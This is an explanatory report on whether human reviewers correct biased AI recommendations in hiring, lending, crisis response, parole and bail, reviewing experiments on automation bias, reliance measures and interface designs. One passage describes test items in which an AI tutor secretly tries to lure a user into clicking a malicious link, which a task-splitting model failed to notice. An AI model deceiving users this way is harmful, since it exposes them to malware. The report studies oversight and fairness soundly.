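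To calculate d′, someone has to decide which recommendations are unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells a system for choosing whom to interview and defines fairness as meeting minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an employer's reviewers must apply the seller's definition, and they may understand fairness differently. The same override could then count as a hit under one definition and a false alarm under the other.

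A reviewer can also treat two groups differently even when she judges cases equally well in both. Suppose she overrides 40 percent of unfair refusals and 20 percent of fair ones in group A, but requires stronger evidence to override a refusal in group B. With the same ability to tell unfair refusals from fair ones (d′ = 0.59), she might override 20 percent of unfair refusals in B, half the rate in A, and 8 percent of fair ones.

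In an early study from 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without a risk score, and asked them to decide, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes. Participants were more willing to go above the score for black defendants, as one would expect if they needed less evidence to raise their estimate of a black defendant's risk.

### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

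*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking.

The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much they would repay a lender if the 100 points they borrowed grew to 300. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task.

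The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The team had first tried reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once. Leaving out the two attributes reduced accuracy from about 92 to 84.5 percent in lending, and by a similar amount in hiring.

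Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without a model, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had. They warned that relying on the generic model might lead to discrimination, and said that relying on the fair one would avoid it.

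Participants barely followed either model. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers had predicted that participants would follow the fair model more often, but they followed both about equally and afterwards rated them as equally fair. If every recommendation from the generic model counts as unfair, the participants' d′ was about zero. This measure is crude because many of the generic model's recommendations would have been the same without the bias. Still, the researchers had told participants which model was biased, so they did not have to detect it themselves.

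EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short account of the study, emphasises that people were just as likely to follow either kind of model. This is accurate, but could suggest that professionals obeyed a biased machine. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This reluctance cost participants money. Recruiters with the generic model hired people who did 60 sums on average, but the average would have been 65 if they had always followed it.

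Even so, the models changed whom participants chose. Without a model, participants favoured women, although 51 percent of the whole sample had said they preferred male applicants. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared. According to the conference paper, the generic model turned a bias against men into a bias against women, but the detailed analysis in the full report finds this reversal only among male participants. Across the whole sample, the generic model reduced the gender disparity because its bias towards men offset the participants' bias towards women. A disparity can therefore shrink even when nobody corrects a biased recommendation.

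The results for nationality were worse. The generic model made participants less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. German participants had shown that bias, and the fair model did not reduce it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce 7 units of work and a man 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman seems better by at least 2. With an accurate model, the employer sees the difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might wrongly guess 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no evidence of this effect. Participants' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about equally whether they used either model or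 none.

Interviews with 13 of the participants may help explain why the warning about discrimination had so little effect. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German participant asked whether the decision should take the candidate's side or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said it depended on company policy. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems. Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

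A study of thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But training a reviewer to spot bias will not change her decisions if she already notices that the model rates Italians lower and believes this benefits the bank.

### Biased shortlists at the University of Washington

Participants in another experiment followed biased recommendations closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who each did four hiring tasks online. In each task, the participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similarly good résumés. The fifth was an unqualified decoy. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled each candidate's race.

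Participants had to fill three places from two pairs of candidates and a decoy, so anyone who avoided the decoy had to pick both candidates from one pair and one from the other. The researchers measured how often participants picked both white men.

Participants completed the first task without recommendations. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each pair, while severely biased ones named both candidates from one pair and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and used either those rates or their reverse. In the table, each "model" column gives the share of recommendations that favoured white candidates, and each "participants" column gives the estimated probability that participants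 favoured them.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: model | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: model | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
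| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Under severe bias, their choices fell 9 to 15 percentage points short of the recommendations. The shortlists were less lopsided than the 90 percent figure suggests, because someone who picked both white candidates still had to give the third place to someone else. For high-status jobs under severe bias, white candidates made up about 63 percent of those picked, compared with 50 percent without recommendations.

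HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Wilson as saying that people were willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious. A simpler explanation for why participants stopped short of severe bias but not moderate bias is that they rejected a small share of recommendations regardless of which candidate was recommended. If they rejected one in ten, they would end up ten points short of a model that always favours white candidates, but only about five points short of one that favours them 74 percent of the time, because some of the rejections would then benefit white candidates.

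Each participant also saw only one set of recommendations at each level of bias, so nobody could have noticed that a model favoured white candidates three times in four. Since the four main candidates were about equally qualified, picking the recommended ones was a reasonable choice in any single task. The experiment shows how bias reaches final decisions when reviewers find no reason to object in the individual file.

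An exploratory analysis better indicates whether participants noticed the bias. Some said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. When severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, with white men recommended for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved only 4 points on average from what they were without recommendations. When the bias was reversed, their choices moved 49 points. They may have recognised only the familiar bias. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias.

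The final data cover 1,526 of the original 2,300 tasks. The researchers dropped 345 in which participants chose the decoy, and another 429 after finding that the first wave of participants had seen neutral and moderately biased recommendations in the wrong proportions.

In the study, participants who took an implicit association test before the hiring tasks were up to 13 points more likely to favour candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test measures how quickly people link groups (here, races) with ideas (here, high or low status). For high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0 points and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. For low-status jobs, the preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6. News coverage highlighted the test as a possible remedy, and HCAMag reported that bias "dropped 13%", a broader claim than the paper makes.

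The 13 percent figure combines all the tasks, including those with neutral recommendations or none, so it does not measure a reduction in how often people followed the model. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, although the overall pattern was. If the effect is real, it resembles that of the warning that made the reviewer more suspicious of everything. A general shift towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs would counteract a model biased against them, but would add to the bias of a model that already favoured them. The researchers did not find that the intervention made participants better at telling biased recommendations from neutral ones.

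### Why one group resisted and the other complied

The Commission's participants followed even the strongest advice only about 55 percent of the time, while Washington's followed severely biased advice 85 to 90 percent of the time. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Commission's applicants differed in age, income and education, and participants had stated their preferences about each before seeing any advice, so they had their own reasons to choose one applicant over another. Washington's participants had to choose among nearly equal candidates under time pressure, so a recommendation could decide their choice. The Commission's participants were also professionals, while most of Washington's had little or no hiring experience.

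Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* had already examined how a model's accuracy and bias each carry over to its users. Recruiters at Jobindex in Denmark contacted a more balanced group of candidates than the model's top picks. How far people correct a model probably depends on what else they know about the candidates.

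Neither experiment recreated the conditions of a real office. Washington's candidates were invented, and although the Commission's applicants were real people, participants knew only six facts about each of them and earned an average of €6.00 for hiring or €4.40 for lending. Participants in both experiments worked alone, with no colleagues questioning their choices, no complaints from rejected applicants, and no risk of a lawsuit or reprimand. At work, a recruiter who fears a discrimination claim might check recommendations more carefully, while one who fears blame for departing from the model might follow it more often. The experiments were also too short to show whether reviewers learn to recognise a model's bias after months of use.

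### Advice that helps some groups more than others

Even good advice can widen a gap if reviewers use it better for one group than for another. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs of light and dark skin. Help from a deep learning system made both dermatologists and generalists more accurate overall, but it widened the generalists' accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

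One possible reason, in signal detection terms, is that generalists who have seen fewer cases on dark skin may find it harder to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one. Their d′ would then be lower for patients with dark skin, who would benefit less from the same system. Bad advice can mislead specialists too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

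### Giving reviewers more than one file

If a single case contains too little evidence of unfairness, an organisation can give reviewers information from outside the case. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts users to outputs that may be unfair. At the least, a reviewer can use an alert to decide which case to check. With experience, she might learn to predict where the system goes wrong. Unlike a general warning, an accurate monitor could raise her d′ (her ability to distinguish biased recommendations from fair ones), because it flags particular recommendations.

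Other tools show the pattern across many cases and leave users to interpret it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested one with 35 human resources professionals and 35 job seekers. Participants had to identify the group that faced the most bias, decide how much weight to give different fairness measures, and investigate the causes of the bias. Someone who is good at judging a file may not be good at these tasks. Better information would also have done little to help the Commission's participants, who already knew which model discriminated and followed it as often as the fair one.

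## Which changes to the screen and the workflow reduce over-reliance?

Besides warning reviewers about bias, researchers have tried changing the screen or the order of the work. Some changes have reviewers decide before they see the recommendation, or answer only parts of the question. Others reword the recommendation, explain it, or show it next to a measure of the model's bias. Most of these changes are meant to stop people accepting wrong advice, which they can do without making decisions fairer.

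### Two measures of reliance

Suppose a reviewer makes a yes-or-no judgment, sees the recommendation, and then makes the final decision. If her first judgment matches the recommendation, she has no reason to change it. If they differ, one of them is right, and her next step shows how she handles advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, for these disagreements:

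- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the reviewer was first right and the model was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which she stayed right.
- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the model was right. It is the share of these cases in which she switched to the right answer.

To compare groups, an organisation calculates both measures separately for each group. In a hypothetical example, reviewers judge 100 claims from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, the reviewer's first judgment and the model's are both right on 50 claims, both wrong on 10, and different on the other 40.

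| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer first right, model wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Stayed right | 16 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Reviewer first wrong, model right | 20 | 20 |
| Switched to the right answer | 10 | 16 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Right at first, of all 100 claims | 70 | 70 |
| Right in the end, of all 100 claims | 76 | 76 |

Accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent in both groups, but reviewers gave in to wrong advice on ten claims in group B and only four in group A. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this difference. If all the wrong advice in B but only half in A was to refuse valid claims, and reviewers in A gave in to both kinds of wrong advice equally often, then ten honest people in B and two in A lost their money because a reviewer followed the model. An agency that cares about fairness therefore also has to distinguish wrong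 advice to refuse from wrong advice to pay.

When these reviewers disagree with the model about group A, they reject 80 percent of wrong advice and 50 percent of right advice. For group B, they reject 50 percent of wrong advice and 20 percent of right advice. d′ is 0.84 for both groups, so the reviewers tell right advice from wrong equally well in each but defer to the model more readily for group B. A design that made them more sceptical would raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance, so reporting only relative self-reliance would make any such design look successful.

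Both measures leave out every case in which the reviewer and the model agreed, so the samples quickly become small. With 20 cases per group, even a 30-point difference has only borderline statistical significance.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Someone who sees a recommendation first may read the file looking for reasons to agree with it. If she has to decide first, she must form a view from the evidence, and she can use any later disagreement with the recommendation to identify cases that need a second look. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice. Other versions delay the recommendation or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea to wide attention in research on AI advice and reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

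Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and offering a second opinion among the changes that improved reliance in the studies they reviewed. Across the review, however, they count seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. The most common measures were accuracy (in 16 of the 22 studies), over-reliance (13) and relative AI reliance (10), none of which by itself compares groups of people affected by the decisions.

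The main drawback of asking for a first judgment is the effort it takes. According to Raees and Papangelis, people weigh the effort of checking advice against the value of getting the answer right. They would check more carefully before emailing their boss than when labelling the mood of a tweet. A reviewer with a long queue may enter a quick guess just to see the recommendation, in which case the extra step doesn't lead to more thought.

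Judging first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined questions that participants got wrong despite seeing a correct AI suggestion. On some questions involving long texts, participants seemed to have formed a strong opinion on first reading and then overridden the suggestion. They did not have to record a first answer, so the example only illustrates the risk.

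Suppose cognitive forcing led reviewers at the hypothetical agency to treat advice about group B as they now treat advice about group A. They would stick with their own right answer against wrong advice on 16 claims instead of 10, but good advice would lead them to correct a wrong answer on 10 claims instead of 16. Accuracy would still be 76 percent. Six more honest people in B would be paid despite the model's wrong advice, but six more of the reviewers' own mistakes would go uncorrected. Honest people in B would be better off if those mistakes were payments on false claims, but if they were refusals of sound claims, the number of honest people refused would not change.

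### Describing a risk instead of prescribing an action

A model's output can recommend a decision, or it can describe something about the case and leave the decision to the reviewer. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested both kinds of output on 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or the police, and the instructions were to choose the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

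The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants had no model, and the others saw advice from either an unbiased language model or a biased one, which was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. The researchers created the biased model by retraining GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

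Some participants saw the model's output as prescriptive advice, such as a recommendation to call the police. Others saw the same output as descriptive advice, which flagged a risk of violence whenever the model would have recommended calling the police and showed no flag otherwise.

The table gives odds ratios for sending the police. A ratio of 1 means that race or religion made no difference. If the chance of sending the police to a white man is 30 percent, a ratio of 1.54 means a chance of about 40 percent for an African-American man on the same call.

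| Participants | Comparison | No model | Biased model, prescriptive | Biased model, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios under biased prescriptive advice differ significantly from 1, and none of the others do. Clinical experience offered little protection.

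A significant result next to a non-significant one does not prove that the two differ. Comparing them directly, using the published confidence intervals, gives clear evidence that descriptive advice reduced the religious disparity for both clinicians and non-experts. The evidence on race is weaker, because the difference is not significant for clinicians or non-experts separately and is only just significant when they are combined.

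Descriptive advice had a cost, which appears in how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so:

| Participants | Unbiased, prescriptive | Biased, prescriptive | Unbiased, descriptive | Biased, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Non-experts did not significantly follow the flags from either model. The new wording protected them from the biased model by making them disregard advice in general, so they would also have missed any benefit from a good model. Clinicians did better, following the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignoring the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might not have resisted an equally biased model that raised fewer flags.

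The experiment measured disparity and how far people followed the advice. It had no record of which men would really have become violent, so it cannot show whether descriptive advice led to better decisions overall. The finding that participants were unbiased without a model may also be partly due to the summaries, which stated race outright and in one example explained that a man had taken no drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, accent or photograph might have brought out prejudices that these summaries did not.

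*Owning Decisions*, an article on decision support and responsibility, argues that descriptive systems let a person make the value judgments about what to do, but can still favour certain goals and values. For example, a hotline that flags the risk of violence but not the risk that police officers will hurt a frightened man emphasises one danger over the other before anyone decides how to respond.

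An organisation can also turn descriptive output back into a recommendation. Adam and colleagues note that some courts translate risk scores into recommended actions on pretrial release, and a judge may value such a recommendation as protection from blame if the release goes wrong. DWP instead hides the risk rating from its employees, so they have no advice to follow.

### Splitting the task

Another approach is to divide a decision into smaller questions and have people answer some of them. A benefits officer might be asked only whether the documents explain a claimant's monthly income, without being told that the model considers the claim high risk. Her answer would then be independent of the model's assessment. In the earlier example of a sister repaying a loan, the officer would be more likely to notice the repayments if she was looking for an explanation than if she was checking a fraud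 flag.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this on general questions, including fact-finding, reading comprehension, science, and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. They used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and focused on the questions where its confidence was lowest. One group of participants worked without the model but could use the internet. A second group saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. For a third group, the model split each question into parts and answered them, and participants helped with the parts where its confidence was below 80 percent. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

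| Condition | Accuracy where the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Saw the model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Answered parts of the question | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two answers helped significantly only when the model was right. When it was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions in 61 percent of responses. Splitting the task made no significant difference compared with no help, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, the estimated effect of splitting the task was an improvement of 1.2 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 8.7.

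Xu and colleagues say task splitting did not lead to over-reliance because participants answered the parts without seeing the model's answers. But by their own description, the screen showed the model's proposed answer to each part. The experiment therefore does not test whether hiding those answers helps. Each condition also had different participants, so nobody can count how many were right at first and then misled.

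How the model split the questions mattered a great deal. Splitting them raised accuracy most on reading comprehension, from 37.5 percent for people working without help to 62.5 percent, but the model alone did equally well there, and it asked participants for help with almost none of the parts. On questions that required looking up several separate facts, accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 45 percent for people working without help and 30 percent for the model alone. On graduate-level science questions, which require fitting many constraints together, accuracy fell from 50 to 8 percent. The three sets were small, with 16, 20 and 12 questions respectively.

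The final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about deceptive behaviour. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the question into ten parts about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

A welfare agency could make the same mistake. If a model divides a claim into questions about dates, amounts and account numbers, a reviewer can answer every one correctly without considering whether the payments have an innocent explanation. People who know the work should choose the questions, and someone other than the model should probably make the final decision. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not compare groups of people, so their results don't show whether splitting a task reduces disparity.

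### Explaining a recommendation

Many studies find that explanations make people more willing to accept a model's advice, although they are a popular remedy because they seem to let reviewers check its reasoning. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. Raees and Papangelis classify explanations that list influential features, and those that show similar cases, as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

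Explanations are more likely to help when they make advice easier to check. A reviewer can verify a claim in seconds if the explanation points to page 14 of a contract, but a chart showing that employment status contributed 0.3 to a score gives her nothing to check. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they directed people to the relevant part of a long text. Some types of explanation also lead people to scrutinize advice more than others do. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to recommend something else. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) cites a study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance in a clinical setting by 21 percent compared with scores for each feature.

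Reviewers may see a model's bias in an explanation and follow its recommendation anyway. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 online participants to predict whether people would repay small loans on time. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that women were less likely to have repaid, and trained models on these data. Some participants saw applicants' gender (direct bias), while others saw applicants' universities, some of which were women's colleges (proxy bias). In each set of ten applicants, the model approved three of five men and two of five women.

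All participants saw the model's predictions, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed. The chart made participants more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the bias was direct, but not when it was by proxy. In both cases, participants who saw the chart approved significantly fewer women, while their approval of men barely changed. One participant who knew about the bias wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to." Others concluded from the chart that an applicant had attended a bad college, when the model had penalised the college only because it admitted women.

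The explanations also made participants more accurate. Women in these data were less likely to repay, so following the model's bias led to more correct predictions. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations would have looked like an improvement.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) studied explanations in a task where participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The explanations changed how fair participants thought the model was, which was related to how closely they followed it. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted words related to gender instead of words relevant to the job. Participants suspected bias, but these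 overrides were no more accurate.

Schoeffer and colleagues found that when explanations seemed relevant to the task, participants relied on the model in a way that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes, such as labelling a female surgeon a nurse. A biased model is therefore harder to correct when its explanations seem relevant than when they show that it uses gender. Removing gender from a model's inputs could make its remaining bias less visible to reviewers.

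Kuhl and Bush tested how working with a biased model affects people's own judgment afterward. Participants acted as hiring managers and made 60 choices between two candidates, first 20 alone, then 20 with recommendations, then 20 alone again. When the pair was a man and a woman, the supposed AI assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. Half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for instance that the other candidate would have been recommended with better education. These explanations were false, since gender alone had decided the recommendation.

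Participants followed about 70 percent of recommendations when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only 8 of 294 participants reported a systematic bias. More may have noticed one, because the question about the tool was optional and open-ended, and about a third of participants gave no substantive answer.

When participants later chose alone again, those who had seen no explanations moved towards the gender the assistant had favoured, and those who had seen explanations moved away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked people into resisting the assistant's preference. This analysis used only the 130 participants who had seen equally qualified pairs both before and after the recommendations. It shows that the explanations changed the direction of the shift (p = 0.003), but not that either shift differed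 from zero.

By contrast, an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that explanations made decisions more unfair, even after participants lost access to the model. Both studies found that working with a biased model can change how people decide without it. An office that withdraws such a model should therefore also check its reviewers' later decisions. If Kuhl and Bush are right about the reversal, those decisions may be unfair to the group the model favoured.

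### Displaying the model's bias

A screen can also show how the model treats different groups. After participants had made ten decisions, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model approved women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this figure above 80 percent. Some of the participants who could see applicants' universities also learned which colleges women mostly attended. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

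Without explanations, this information did not significantly change the balance of approvals between men and women. Participants who learned about both the bias and the colleges became more likely to call the model unfair, but they did not make fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that participants did not know which individual predictions to overturn. One participant thought an applicant's college was women-only but could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased.

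The same information did help with proxy bias when participants also saw explanations. They approved more women, and the balance between women and men improved significantly, though accuracy fell by about one percentage point when they had also learned about the colleges. With direct bias, they also approved more women, but the balance did not improve significantly.

This improvement mostly undid the damage from the explanations. Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in fairness between decisions made with both explanations and information about the bias and decisions made with neither. An organisation that already shows explanations therefore has a reason to disclose the model's bias, but the experiment does not support introducing both to make decisions fairer. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, because every participant received the information about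 bias between the two sets of applicants.

Daish and colleagues put a chart of the model's racial bias on the same screen as each recommendation. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole to people described in criminal records from Florida. The researchers altered the records so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations, and 32 with both recommendations and the chart, and the order of these stages varied.

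Instead of using a real model, the researchers made the recommendations right half the time for every group and generated the charts from random numbers. A chart showing high bias was therefore no clue that a particular recommendation was wrong. This let the researchers control what participants saw, but it meant the experiment could not test whether accurate information about bias helps people find a model's mistakes.

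Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between black and white candidates and between men and women. The table compares the average differences with what chance alone would produce if everyone were 60 percent accurate for every group, which is close to participants' actual accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected from chance |
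|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Chance produces large gaps when there are few decisions. With eight decisions, each participant judges four men and four women. Someone with no bias might easily get three of the men right and two of the women, which is a gap of 25 percentage points. With 32 decisions, gaps due to chance tend to be smaller.

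The reported gaps shrink at about the rate expected by chance. The gap by sex fell as much as the gap by race, although the charts were about race. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not significantly affect their results, but the figures in the table suggest otherwise. A fair test would give every condition the same number of decisions.

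The charts did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the recommendations (58.9 percent without charts, 56.6 percent with them). When the charts were shown, 63 percent of the people whom participants refused parole were actual reoffenders, compared with 53 percent for recommendations alone, but overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants correctly identified how biased the model was only 65 percent of the time, and whom it was biased against only 60 percent of the time.

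### What reviewers rely on instead

A reviewer who relies less on the model relies more on her own judgment, which may also be biased. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose she follows the model in a share w of cases and her own judgment in the rest, and that which cases she follows it in has nothing to do with group or evidence. The gap between groups in her final decisions is then:

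final gap = w × model's gap + (1 − w) × reviewer's own gap

Suppose the model recommends refusing group B 10 percentage points more often than group A. The table shows how the gap in final decisions changes as the reviewer follows the model less. A negative number means she refuses group A more often.

| Reviewer's own gap | Follows the model 80% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 2 |
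| 20 points against B | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 points against A | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Reducing reliance helps in the first row and hurts in the second. In the third, it helps until the two biases cancel out, and reducing it further creates a gap in the other direction. The formula is only a rough guide because real reviewers choose when to follow the model, but it helps explain why the same design could have different effects in different offices.

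Adam and colleagues' participants showed no detectable bias without a model, so any change that weakened the biased model's influence would have brought their decisions closer to equality. The German professionals in the Commission's experiment favoured Germans over Italians when deciding alone. If an office with reviewers like them had a fair model and switched to descriptive advice, the gap between groups might widen, because the reviewers would fall back on their own preferences.

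Few studies measure enough to tell these situations apart. In their 2021 survey, Lai and colleagues found that research on fairness mostly asked people how fair an AI system seemed, and that few studies measured bias in people's decisions. Among the newer experiments, Adam, Goyal, Schoeffer, Daish and Kuhl and their respective colleagues all measured some form of disparity, while Xu and colleagues measured only accuracy. Goyal's participants always saw the model's predictions, so the disparity in their unaided decisions is unknown. Their decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition, which suggests that their unaided disparity was smaller than the model's or in the opposite direction.

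An agency can estimate the gap between groups in its reviewers' own decisions by having them judge a random sample of files without the model. If it asks for a first judgment on every file, it already has this data, though reviewers may take less care when they know a recommendation is coming. If reviewers refuse about a third of claims, the agency would need around 700 files from each group to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points.

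## What happened when judges were given risk scores?

American courts have used risk scores for decades, so their records show how professionals use advice when they are accountable for the results. After an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the accused may go home until the trial. She can accept his promise to return or set money bail, a sum he must deposit before he leaves jail. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring him back to court and keep the public safe, so the judge has to predict, often within minutes, how he will behave.

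Setting bail too high can do great harm. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 case in which a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose their job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

### Lopsided feedback

If a judge releases a man who then robs someone, everyone can see the mistake, but if she sets bail he cannot pay, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for every hearing. The selective labels problem therefore affects judges as well as researchers, because judges can be blamed only for mistaken releases. McKay suggests that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher, in lending and mental health care as well as in court.

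Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turns the argument into a simple rule. A judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

Misconduct means that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested. The harm to the judge is the criticism she would face for it. A defendant who cannot pay money bail is detained.

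Suppose half of defendants cannot pay bail, and a judge considers a release that ends in misconduct five times as bad as a detention. She will set money bail for anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of misconduct. If an official recommendation to release halves the criticism she would face for a bad release, because she can point to the recommendation, her threshold doubles to 20 percent, although she has learned nothing new about any defendant. She would now release a man with a 15 percent chance of misconduct without requiring him to pay.

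Albright gives anecdotal evidence that recommendations provide this kind of cover. New York judges have routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Departing from harsh advice can expose officials to blame. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

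The rule oversimplifies by assuming that judges care only about their reputations, but it leads to a testable prediction. If recommendations only convey information, giving one to a judge who already knows the risk level should change nothing. If they protect judges from blame, a recommendation to release should lead to more releases.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an unchanged score

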